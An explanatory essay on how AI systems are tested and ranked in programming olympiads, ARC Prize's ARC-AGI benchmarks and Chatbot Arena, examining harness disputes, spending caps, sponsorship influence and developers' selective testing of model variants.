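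The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent from August 9 to 15, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems, above the gold threshold of 361.12. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, believe that the system was the first AI to beat the top human on any IOI problem set.

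NVIDIA's researchers ran the system during the olympiad, before the problems became public. They used the same submission platform as the contestants and kept to the same time limits, 50-submission limit and ban on internet access. They thank the olympiad organisation for its time and support, so the organisers evidently knew about the project. But the researchers acknowledge that the run was unofficial and unsupervised, and the olympiad did not include it in the rankings, so NVIDIA could presumably have chosen not to publish a bad score.

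The method relied on producing programs in bulk:

1. For each problem, the system wrote up to 200 candidate programs and grouped those that were similar.
2. It submitted one program from each of ten groups.
3. It used the judge's scores to write the next batch, and repeated this until it had made four rounds of submissions.
4. In the fifth and last round it wrote up to 1,000 candidates, ran them on test data that it had generated itself, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

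This adds up to as many as 1,800 programs for one problem, from which the system picked 50. At its peak, the run used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. To gain speed, the researchers lowered the model's numerical precision and made other changes, which raised the amount of text generated per chip 3.7-fold but cut the model's average score for a single attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that human contestants did not have comparable resources.

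The margin over Xu was also less secure than a single score suggests. When the researchers ran their standard procedure five more times after the contest, the scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run would have lost to him. Every run scored far above gold level, so this affects only the claim to have beaten the best human.

The Decoder had expected the 2026 IOI to be OpenAI's next target after AtCoder. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have announced a score, though either may have tried the problems in private. A promotional article, 中华网's *第38届国际信息学奥林匹克竞赛塔什干落幕 中国教育科技企业为金牌选手颁发奖学金* (2026), reports that OpenAI was at the opening ceremony alongside Huawei and a Chinese education company. If so, OpenAI was still at least attending the event, and may have been supporting it.

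### Entering without the developer

A developer's models can compete in a contest without the developer's involvement. On December 14, 2025, ALE-Agent, an agent built by the Japanese start-up Sakana AI, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. The agent relied entirely on other companies' models, making 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

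ALE-Agent wrote many programs in parallel and used what it learned from the results to write better ones. Its first submission, two hours into the contest, put it first in the provisional standings. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models, and found that the agent had used a method he had not anticipated. The effort cost about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees, or roughly 20 cents per call.

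The agent won this contest, but its results over several contests gave it a rating equivalent to 66th place among active users. The field was also broader than the hand-picked dozen at the World Tour Finals. Even so, Sakana won in real time with commercially available models, five months after OpenAI's internal model had come second.

AtCoder had given Sakana special permission to enter, and the two had worked together on ALE-Bench, a benchmark built from AtCoder's contests. OpenAI and Google needed no such arrangement. They earned a little from Sakana's calls to their models, and a poor result would have reflected mostly on Sakana, but they gave up control over how their models appeared. It is also hard to say how much credit either company deserves, because Sakana has not yet worked out which parts of its design contributed most.

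In November 2026 a Chinese technology outlet ran a less careful test of this kind, trying three models on a five-day-old problem from Codeforces, another contest site. Of the 519 people in the original contest, only the winner had solved it, after almost 110 minutes. *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (网易, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in 12.5 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 15.5. Both programs passed the outlet's own checks on small cases, but the outlet did not submit them to the Codeforces judge.

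Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution on its first try. It output a request to run a program that would check its guess, but the outlet had switched off its tools. In that test, GPT could run commands, and Gemini could both run commands and write files. On an easier problem from the same contest, all three models produced solutions that agreed with the outlet's checks. Claude's apparent failure on the harder problem was largely due to the harness, which Anthropic did not control. A developer that enters a contest itself can at least make sure its model has the tools it needs.

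### Sponsorship and the rules

OpenAI sponsored all three events at which it announced results in 2025. The IOI had lost a major sponsor after 2024, and in its published minutes it thanks OpenAI as one of several new ones. In February, *The 2025 ICPC World Finals* (ICPCNews, 2025) listed only Huawei and JetBrains as ICPC sponsors. By the finals, ICPC director Bill Poucher was also naming OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Sia.az's *ICPC Foundation President highlights Azerbaijan's host role in World Finals*.

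The visible return for the developers was the chance to reach excellent young programmers. OpenAI had a message on AtCoder's contest pages. At the IOI's conference, two OpenAI researchers gave a "Sponsor Talk" on the path from competitive programming to AI reasoning models, according to the agenda in IOI 2025's *IOI Conference*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had stands at the ICPC finals, according to Baku Convention Center's *The 49th ICPC World Finals Baku 2025*.

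OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who once came second at the finals, also wrote a welcome note for the ICPC brochure. A commenter in pykello's online discussion *ICPC 2025 World Finals Results* quotes him as predicting that AI would eventually solve even the hardest contest problems seen so far. OpenAI recruits people like Pachocki, so this exposure may be worth the fee whether or not its model wins, although neither OpenAI nor the organisers have put a value on it.

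There is no public evidence that sponsorship changed the rules or the scoring in OpenAI's favour. The evidence from AtCoder suggests the opposite. OpenAI lost there in 2025, and in 2026 the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour humans and offered extra money for beating OpenAI's system. The less restrictive environment OpenAI had at the ICPC looks more like special treatment, but Google DeepMind was also a sponsor and apparently competed without it. Sponsoring a final was also not the only way into AtCoder's contests, since Sakana entered by special permission.

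Sponsorship could more plausibly affect whether an exhibition match takes place and how much the organiser asks the company to disclose. NVIDIA published its peak chip count and Sakana published its calls and costs, but the accounts of OpenAI's and Google's runs contain no comparable figures. An organiser that depends on a company's money may be reluctant to ask for such figures, though this is a guess because the sponsorship contracts are not public.

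## The ARC Prize and its dispute over test conditions

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost of the run, a figure that OpenAI and Google did not give for their programming-contest runs. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies, so it has some reason to keep them happy. In July 2026, OpenAI publicly disputed how ARC Prize had tested one of its models, and in September ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's next flagship model under two sets of conditions.

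ARC Prize designs its ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task without training, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

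ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal. The score depends on the number of actions as well as on finishing. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 people and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model loses points for using more actions than the baseline but gets no bonus for using fewer. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved half the games.

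### The prize competition

ARC Prize runs a prize competition and a separate leaderboard for commercial models. The 2026 competition offered $2 million and accepted entries from March 25 to November 2. Entrants submit a program to Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and Kaggle runs it without internet access on hidden tasks, so the program cannot call GPT, Claude or any other model that runs only on its developer's servers. Before entrants receive their official scores, ARC Prize also requires them to release their own code and methods under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

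To enter its best model, a frontier developer would have to give the model away, and it would be worth much more than the full $2 million in prize money.

Leading entrants nonetheless built on developers' models. ARC Prize awarded a first $37,500 milestone prize for the leading ARC-AGI-3 entries at the end of June. The winning team, Tufa Labs, used a small open model from Alibaba. The next two entrants both used Google's Gemma 4 31B and had started from an official ARC Prize template built around GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Google and OpenAI had already released these models for anyone to use, so neither company had to do anything further.

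ARC Prize announced the final results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% grand prize threshold on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize. Across both competitions, 8,466 teams took part.

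The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, lists Chen's total winnings as $442,500 and a team from NVIDIA in third place on ARC-AGI-3, about 13 points behind Tufa Labs. NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, so it probably loses less by publishing a method than a company that sells access to its models would.

### The verified leaderboard

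The verified leaderboard pays no prize. ARC Prize sends hidden tasks to a commercial model through its API and publishes the score and the cost. The developer doesn't have to hand over the model or describe its training, so it can get outside confirmation that the model does well without revealing why.

ARC Prize's tests have attracted the companies that the competition rules keep out. By December 2024, ARC Prize had heard from several large corporate labs that were working on the tests internally (ARC Prize, 2024). During 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI reported ARC-AGI scores in their model cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model.

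At the end of 2025, the best verified commercial model on ARC-AGI-2 was Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. The best competition entry scored 24% at about $0.20 per task. According to ARC Prize, a system that the start-up Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per task. Sakana also used other companies' models, from OpenAI and Google, when it won at AtCoder.

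The two tracks are hard to compare directly. Competition entrants write their own harnesses, and ARC Prize scores them on a more closely guarded set of tasks. Tufa Labs' 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't show that its small model is better than a commercial model with a lower verified score.

### Who gets tested, and when the score comes out

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lets the foundation choose which models to test, but requires a company selling a model through an API to have gross revenue of more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that works generally, and so has less reason to tune the model to one benchmark. The rule keeps out start-ups but doesn't affect leading developers such as Anthropic, which takes in more than 500 times the required amount. Smaller projects can post their results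 on a community leaderboard, which ARC Prize reviews lightly and mostly does not verify.

ARC Prize keeps two sets of hidden tasks. It uses the private set for the competition, where Kaggle can run everything offline. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set and requires a zero data retention agreement, which bars the developer from keeping the tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks could still leak. To check for leaks, it compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks over time. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

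The retention rule may also have affected which models ARC Prize could test. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that ARC Prize had not yet published an ARC-AGI-3 score for Anthropic's Fable when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Months later, Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reported that the new Fable 5.2 could be used with zero data retention, and that the lack of this option had long been an obstacle for corporate customers. The same obstacle may have delayed the ARC-AGI-3 test, but neither source links the two.

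ARC Prize must publish a public model's score within 30 days of finishing the test. If it tests a model before release, it must publish the score within 30 days of the release. Sponsors cannot impose a longer embargo. A developer therefore can't hide a bad verified score for a model it sells, and ARC Prize published scores below 1% for several leading models in 2026. But if a developer has a model tested and then decides not to release it, the deadline never arrives, which leaves some room for selective reporting.

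### The o3 test of December 2024

OpenAI had benefited greatly from ARC Prize's testing before their dispute over harnesses. OpenAI's models had improved slowly on ARC-AGI-1, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) then reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power.

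OpenAI chose both settings, using six samples per task in the cheaper one and 1,024 in the more expensive one. ARC Prize later estimated that the runs cost $2,680 and $456,000, based on the price of a related model, o3-pro. By that estimate, the more expensive run cost $4,560 per task, while people had solved such tasks for about $5 each. Only the cheaper run, which scored 75.7%, was within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit, so only that score counted for first place.

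ARC Prize presented the results with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its research head, Mark Chen, at the last of the company's "12 Days of OpenAI" livestreams. This gave OpenAI an outside organisation's confirmation when publicity was greatest. But ARC Prize also wrote that o3 was not AGI, that it still failed some very easy tasks, and that it might score below 30% on the next version of the test.

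OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks and gave no further details. This was allowed because the public tasks are meant for developers to use, and the semi-private tasks should still have been new to the model. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much it had helped. OpenAI is also the kind of high-revenue company that ARC Prize now expects to have little reason to tune a model to a benchmark.

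When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested. Customers therefore never had access to the model that scored 75.7% and 87.5%. ARC Prize added a notice to its report and said it would test the released model too.

In the report, ARC Prize also said it looked forward to working with OpenAI and others to design future benchmarks. Such cooperation can improve a test, but it makes the tester less independent. A developer has even more influence when it commissions the benchmark.

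### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing reasoning

The leading models' scores fell back to almost zero on ARC-AGI-3. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize studied 160 of their runs and found that the models often noticed what a single action did without working out how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Breakout.

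GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's next series, set a record of 7.8% in July, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon scored 30.2%.

OpenAI gave its explanation on July 29 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Models like Sol write out private reasoning before they act. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

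Bigio and Sanders changed both settings:

1. They kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next.
2. They replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which a summary takes the place of older material when the record gets too long.

Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

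This was a self-test on public games, but it is fairly good evidence that the settings matter. If Sol had seen some of the games in training, that would have helped it under both harnesses, so prior exposure could not easily explain the difference between them.

The test is much weaker evidence that Sol was better than Opus 5, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Anthropic's 30.2%. Opus 5's official score came from a different harness, and ARC Prize uses semi-private games for official scores. The choice of games affected Sol's score, which was 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones under the official harness. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so it would expect lower scores on them. The gap is within the 15 points ARC Prize tolerates when checking outside submissions, but it is large for scores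 this low.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He said that developers may not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but may use general API settings if they did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies raised "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

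Chollet also said that OpenAI had taken part in long discussions with ARC Prize about how to test its models, especially with compaction. The Decoder also asked whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features already available through Anthropic's. If so, the official comparison with Opus 5 was unfair to OpenAI even by ARC Prize's own standard of equal treatment.

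### Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize published the model's results the same day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives separate results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For Astra, it preserved the model's private reasoning and used compaction, the two changes OpenAI had asked for.

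| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

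The widely reported gap between 62.7% and 99.9% compares the best score under each harness, and those scores came from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort held equal, the gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores may be due to chance. The one real oddity is in the Standard scores, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

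The bottom row also complicates OpenAI's July explanation. If "none" means that Astra did little or no private reasoning, the harness had little reasoning to preserve, and much of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from how the harness handled the record of the game. That fits OpenAI's broader point, that the model needs to remember what has happened, better than it fits OpenAI's emphasis on lost reasoning.

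Better memory also saved money and time. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units in which models read and write text) and took less than a third of the time. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW's own launch coverage, according to its later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement in about two months. TNW also reports that OpenAI used the higher score to present Astra as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI and noted that the games have fixed rules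 and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

OpenAI's figure for the test also changed before launch. A draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the adapter score at maximum effort, and the published announcement gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's highest figure was 99.9%. The difference hardly matters for judging the model, but it is a reason for buyers to check the organiser's own table.

### Did the runs break the spending cap?

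ARC Prize's policy limits each run, including semi-private runs, to $10,000. All 12 Astra runs exceeded that limit. The cheapest cost $17,332, the most expensive cost almost five times the limit, and all 12 together cost about $358,500.

ARC Prize may have paid much less. It calculates costs from retail prices and accepts free API credits from developers, so OpenAI may have covered some or all of the bill. That would explain how a small nonprofit could afford the tests, but not how the tests complied with the $10,000 cap. In 2024 ARC Prize used estimated retail costs to decide whether o3 qualified for the leaderboard. The policy still contained the cap in November 2026, more than two months after the Astra results, and ARC Prize's report on those results doesn't mention an exemption.

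A loosely applied cap can make scores less comparable. In the spring, the models on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard had each cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to test, and GPT-5.5 was at about the maximum. There is no evidence that ARC Prize cut that run short. But if it enforced the cap on older models and waived it for Astra, some of Astra's improvement could come from a larger budget. ARC Prize could settle this by stating when the cap applies and whether any run has reached it.

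### What counts as a fair test

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way customers do. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and both ChatGPT and its coding product Codex work that way. On this view, a test that discards the reasoning measures a product OpenAI doesn't sell. Bigio and Sanders therefore recommend that people comparing models rely on tests with both settings enabled.

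ARC Prize's stated principles also give some support to OpenAI's side of the dispute. The foundation tries to test people and AI systems with the same procedure, so that neither benefits from extra information. But a person playing one of the games remembers what they were thinking a move ago, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning after each action puts the model at a disadvantage that no human tester had.

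ARC Prize replies that its Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI ought to manage with it. Every developer also gets the same interface, so differences in scores are less likely to come from one company's better memory software. ARC Prize can also see the notes a model keeps, but not the private reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves.

ARC Prize has a good reason to limit what developers may add: without limits, its leaderboard would largely measure how much work engineers had put into the games. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known ARC-AGI-3 environment with a hand-built harness, at a time when every leading model scored below 1% on the official test. TNW reports that NVIDIA later built a harness with which Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%, cleared every level.

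Chollet's rule deals with that danger reasonably well, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that any customer can use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which score to rank the developers by, and the choice has large effects. Faisal reports that by December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their providers' adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2. His article appeared on a small technology site, and the winners' press release confirms only the competition results, so these three models' scores are less certain than the September ones.

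If they are right, the Standard harness penalizes some models more than others. It lowers Gemini's score by about 48 points and Astra's by about 30, so the ranking depends partly on how well a model performs without its usual memory. The adapter scores, however, are so close to 100% that they hardly separate the best models.

OpenAI's settings are the better test for a buyer who wants to know what a product can do. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of the product. Publishing both results, with costs, is better than choosing one, and ARC Prize has said it will continue to do so.

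OpenAI gained from the change. In July its best official score was 7.8%, and by September it could advertise a near-perfect result measured by ARC Prize. ARC Prize has not said that OpenAI's complaint led to the second harness, but the order of events and Chollet's reply make this likely. Developers can thus try to improve their results on outside tests by arguing about the conditions. OpenAI's argument was public and partly correct, and its rivals could use the new conditions too.

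### Sponsors and safeguards

ARC Prize announced on November 4, 2025, that five "frontier AI labs" had become sponsors. It planned to spend their money on more and better ARC-AGI-3 games, the software to run them, and wider access for researchers. The announcement's text does not name the five labs or give the amount each contributed.

In March 2026, ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress* listed Google as a donor of $100,000, the largest disclosed amount. Other AI companies on the list included Glaive AI ($50,000), Nous Research ($25,000), Prime Intellect ($10,000) and Snorkel ($10,000). Google was the only frontier developer listed; OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta were absent. The list does not mark the five sponsors from November, but unless others gave money without appearing there, most of the five were probably much smaller companies than the phrase "frontier AI labs" suggests.

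Google's $100,000 is less than a third of what the Astra runs cost at retail prices. Free use of models may therefore be worth more to ARC Prize than developers' cash, and an organiser that tests expensive models would struggle without it. ARC Prize says it discloses such support and gives the supplier no control over what it tests or when it publishes.

ARC Prize also denies sponsors access to the hidden tasks. Staff and board members must disclose any shares in a tested company and any advisory role or past or pending job there, and must stay out of decisions about that company's results. ARC Prize can remove results and ban a developer that targets the hidden tasks.

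The promise that donors have no special influence on the benchmarks is harder to reconcile with what ARC Prize has offered them. The March 2026 donor page said that selected donors could join advisory groups and contribute to the criteria for future benchmarks, and that large contributors might be invited to join the board. Donors could advise on criteria without seeing hidden tasks, but a developer would still value a say in what the next benchmark measures. There is no evidence that Google or anyone else used such advice to get an easier test.

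The academic panel offers less protection here than ARC Prize's 2025 announcement suggested. ARC Prize said then that the panel would audit its testing, but the current policy describes a high-level review that doesn't cover every result. Outsiders can do some of the checking because ARC Prize publishes its testing software and replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs, but the replays don't show who paid for a run.

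## Chatbot Arena and private testing before release

A computer can mark ARC Prize's puzzles because they have right answers. Most requests to chatbots don't, so Chatbot Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in the spring of 2023. It later became LMArena, then Arena in 2026. Developers may test models there anonymously before release and drop the ones that do badly, so they risk little by taking part and are unlikely to be embarrassed by the results. This practice has also raised doubts about what the scores mean.

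### How votes become scores

A user types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer it. The user then votes for one answer or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle.

Counting wins would be unfair, since a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. The Arena instead uses a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every competitor a strength, π, and chooses the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. The probability that model A beats model B is

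P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, on the scale that chess ratings use, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Written with scores R, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead therefore loses more than a third of its battles. A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52%.

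The Arena's method can compare two models that have never faced each other, as long as shared opponents connect them. But it assumes that the prompts stay comparable over time and that each score comes from an unbiased sample of battles. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena met neither condition.

### The evidence in *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that had its own models on the Arena. The team disclosed this, and wrote that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. They analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers.

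"The Leaderboard Illusion" drew on about 5,800 battles scraped between January and March 2025 to identify private models. It attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, all from March, just before the company released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's image understanding leaderboard, for a total of 43. On the main leaderboard, Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one and academic labs had none. The data included models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong, so the exact counts are less certain than Meta's large lead.

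Singh and colleagues suspected that private testing had begun earlier. Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and another Gemini version regained the lead a day later. These changes probably came too quickly for the companies to have developed new models in between, but they could have had several variants ready.

Votes and data were also unevenly distributed. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka.

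A developer collects more prompts when its models appear in more battles, because a model that runs on the developer's own servers receives every prompt users send it. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Those prompts can help with later rankings because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge.

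| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, so the models had learned to answer Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

The researchers' last complaint was about retired models. The Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, and the prompts had changed a great deal. The share in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through such a change altered the final ranking. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that retirement can distort a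 ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorted the Arena's.

### How much the best of many scores exaggerates

The study's main charge was that developers could test many variants and publish only the best score. Suppose that a developer tests several equally good variants, and that each measured score contains a random error with standard deviation s. Some variants will be lucky. If the developer picks the highest score, it also picks the luckiest error, and the expected size of that error grows with the number of variants:

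- With 2 variants, the best score is on average about 0.6s too high.
- With 10 variants, it is about 1.5s too high.
- With 27 variants, it is about 2.0s too high.
- With 50 variants, it is about 2.2s too high.

For a model facing equally strong opponents, the win-probability formula gives a standard error, s, of roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. After 1,000 votes, s is about 11 points, so the best of 10 equal variants would score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22. A false lead of 22 points raises the predicted win rate only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close.

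Cohere tried this on the real Arena. It submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers, and they scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The models in the second pair really differ, so choosing between them is not a measurement error. A developer usually finishes training with several candidates, and releasing the one that people like best is ordinary product development. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement noise is still 11. The best measured score will be about 46 points above the average variant, of which about 35 points reflect a real difference and 11 are luck.

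A rival that tests only one variant gets neither the 35 points nor the 11. Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one this way. This is a good reason to give every developer the same chance to test, but it doesn't mean the winner's whole advantage is false.

The error that selection adds to a score also shrinks after release, because the developer did not use the new votes to choose the model. If the Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the 1,000 the developer used, an expected error of 22 points falls to about 7. If the Arena drops the old votes, this error disappears. Both remedies work only if the new votes are for the same model the developer tested.

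### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the study's main claims, including the size of the gain from private testing. Singh and colleagues reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants. LMArena answered that this came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores, and that the real effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. LMArena is right about the simulation. The study also gives two incompatible results, about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena's figure is plausible, since the rough calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each. But the figure leaves out real differences between variants, which LMArena regards as a benefit of testing.

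LMArena also objected that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, and the published study reports the intervals. But a developer that keeps the higher of two scores exploits this noise. The experiment supports the claim that selection raises scores a little, although one pair of copies is not enough to measure how much.

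In response to the charge of secrecy, LMArena pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. In that policy, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, said that developers could test anonymously, withdraw a model and receive the results in private. It did not say that they could test many variants at once. The claim of an unstated policy therefore holds only for testing multiple variants, not for private testing in general.

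LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could submit as many models as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. That counts against the study's claim that OpenAI was a main beneficiary, though some of Cohere's tests were part of the study itself. Meta's heavy use of private testing is undisputed. Nobody has shown that LMArena turned smaller developers away, but those who didn't know about private testing could not have asked for it.

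The argument over open models was largely about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share for open models was 40.9%. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. The two categories total 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to give users a better experience. It later stated in its policies that the score calculation corrects for unequal sampling. If the correction works, the extra battles give a developer more data and make its score more precise, but don't raise it.

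LMArena's last objection was that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the 112% gain is not evidence of a gain on the Arena itself. The study claimed the gain only for ArenaHard but suggested that Arena results would be similar, because the two rankings have a correlation of 98.6%. That correlation comes from comparing different models, and it might not hold for models trained on Arena data. The study therefore shows that the data is useful for Arena-style prompts, but the gain in Arena points remains unknown. LMArena did not dispute the count of 205 retired models and promised to mark retired models clearly.

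### Llama 4

A few weeks before the study appeared, a problem had arisen with Llama 4 that fresh votes could not have solved. When Meta released the models in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked on the Arena was different from the one it released. Meta had customised the ranked version, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

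Willison quotes the Arena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the released version to the leaderboard and promised to update its rules.

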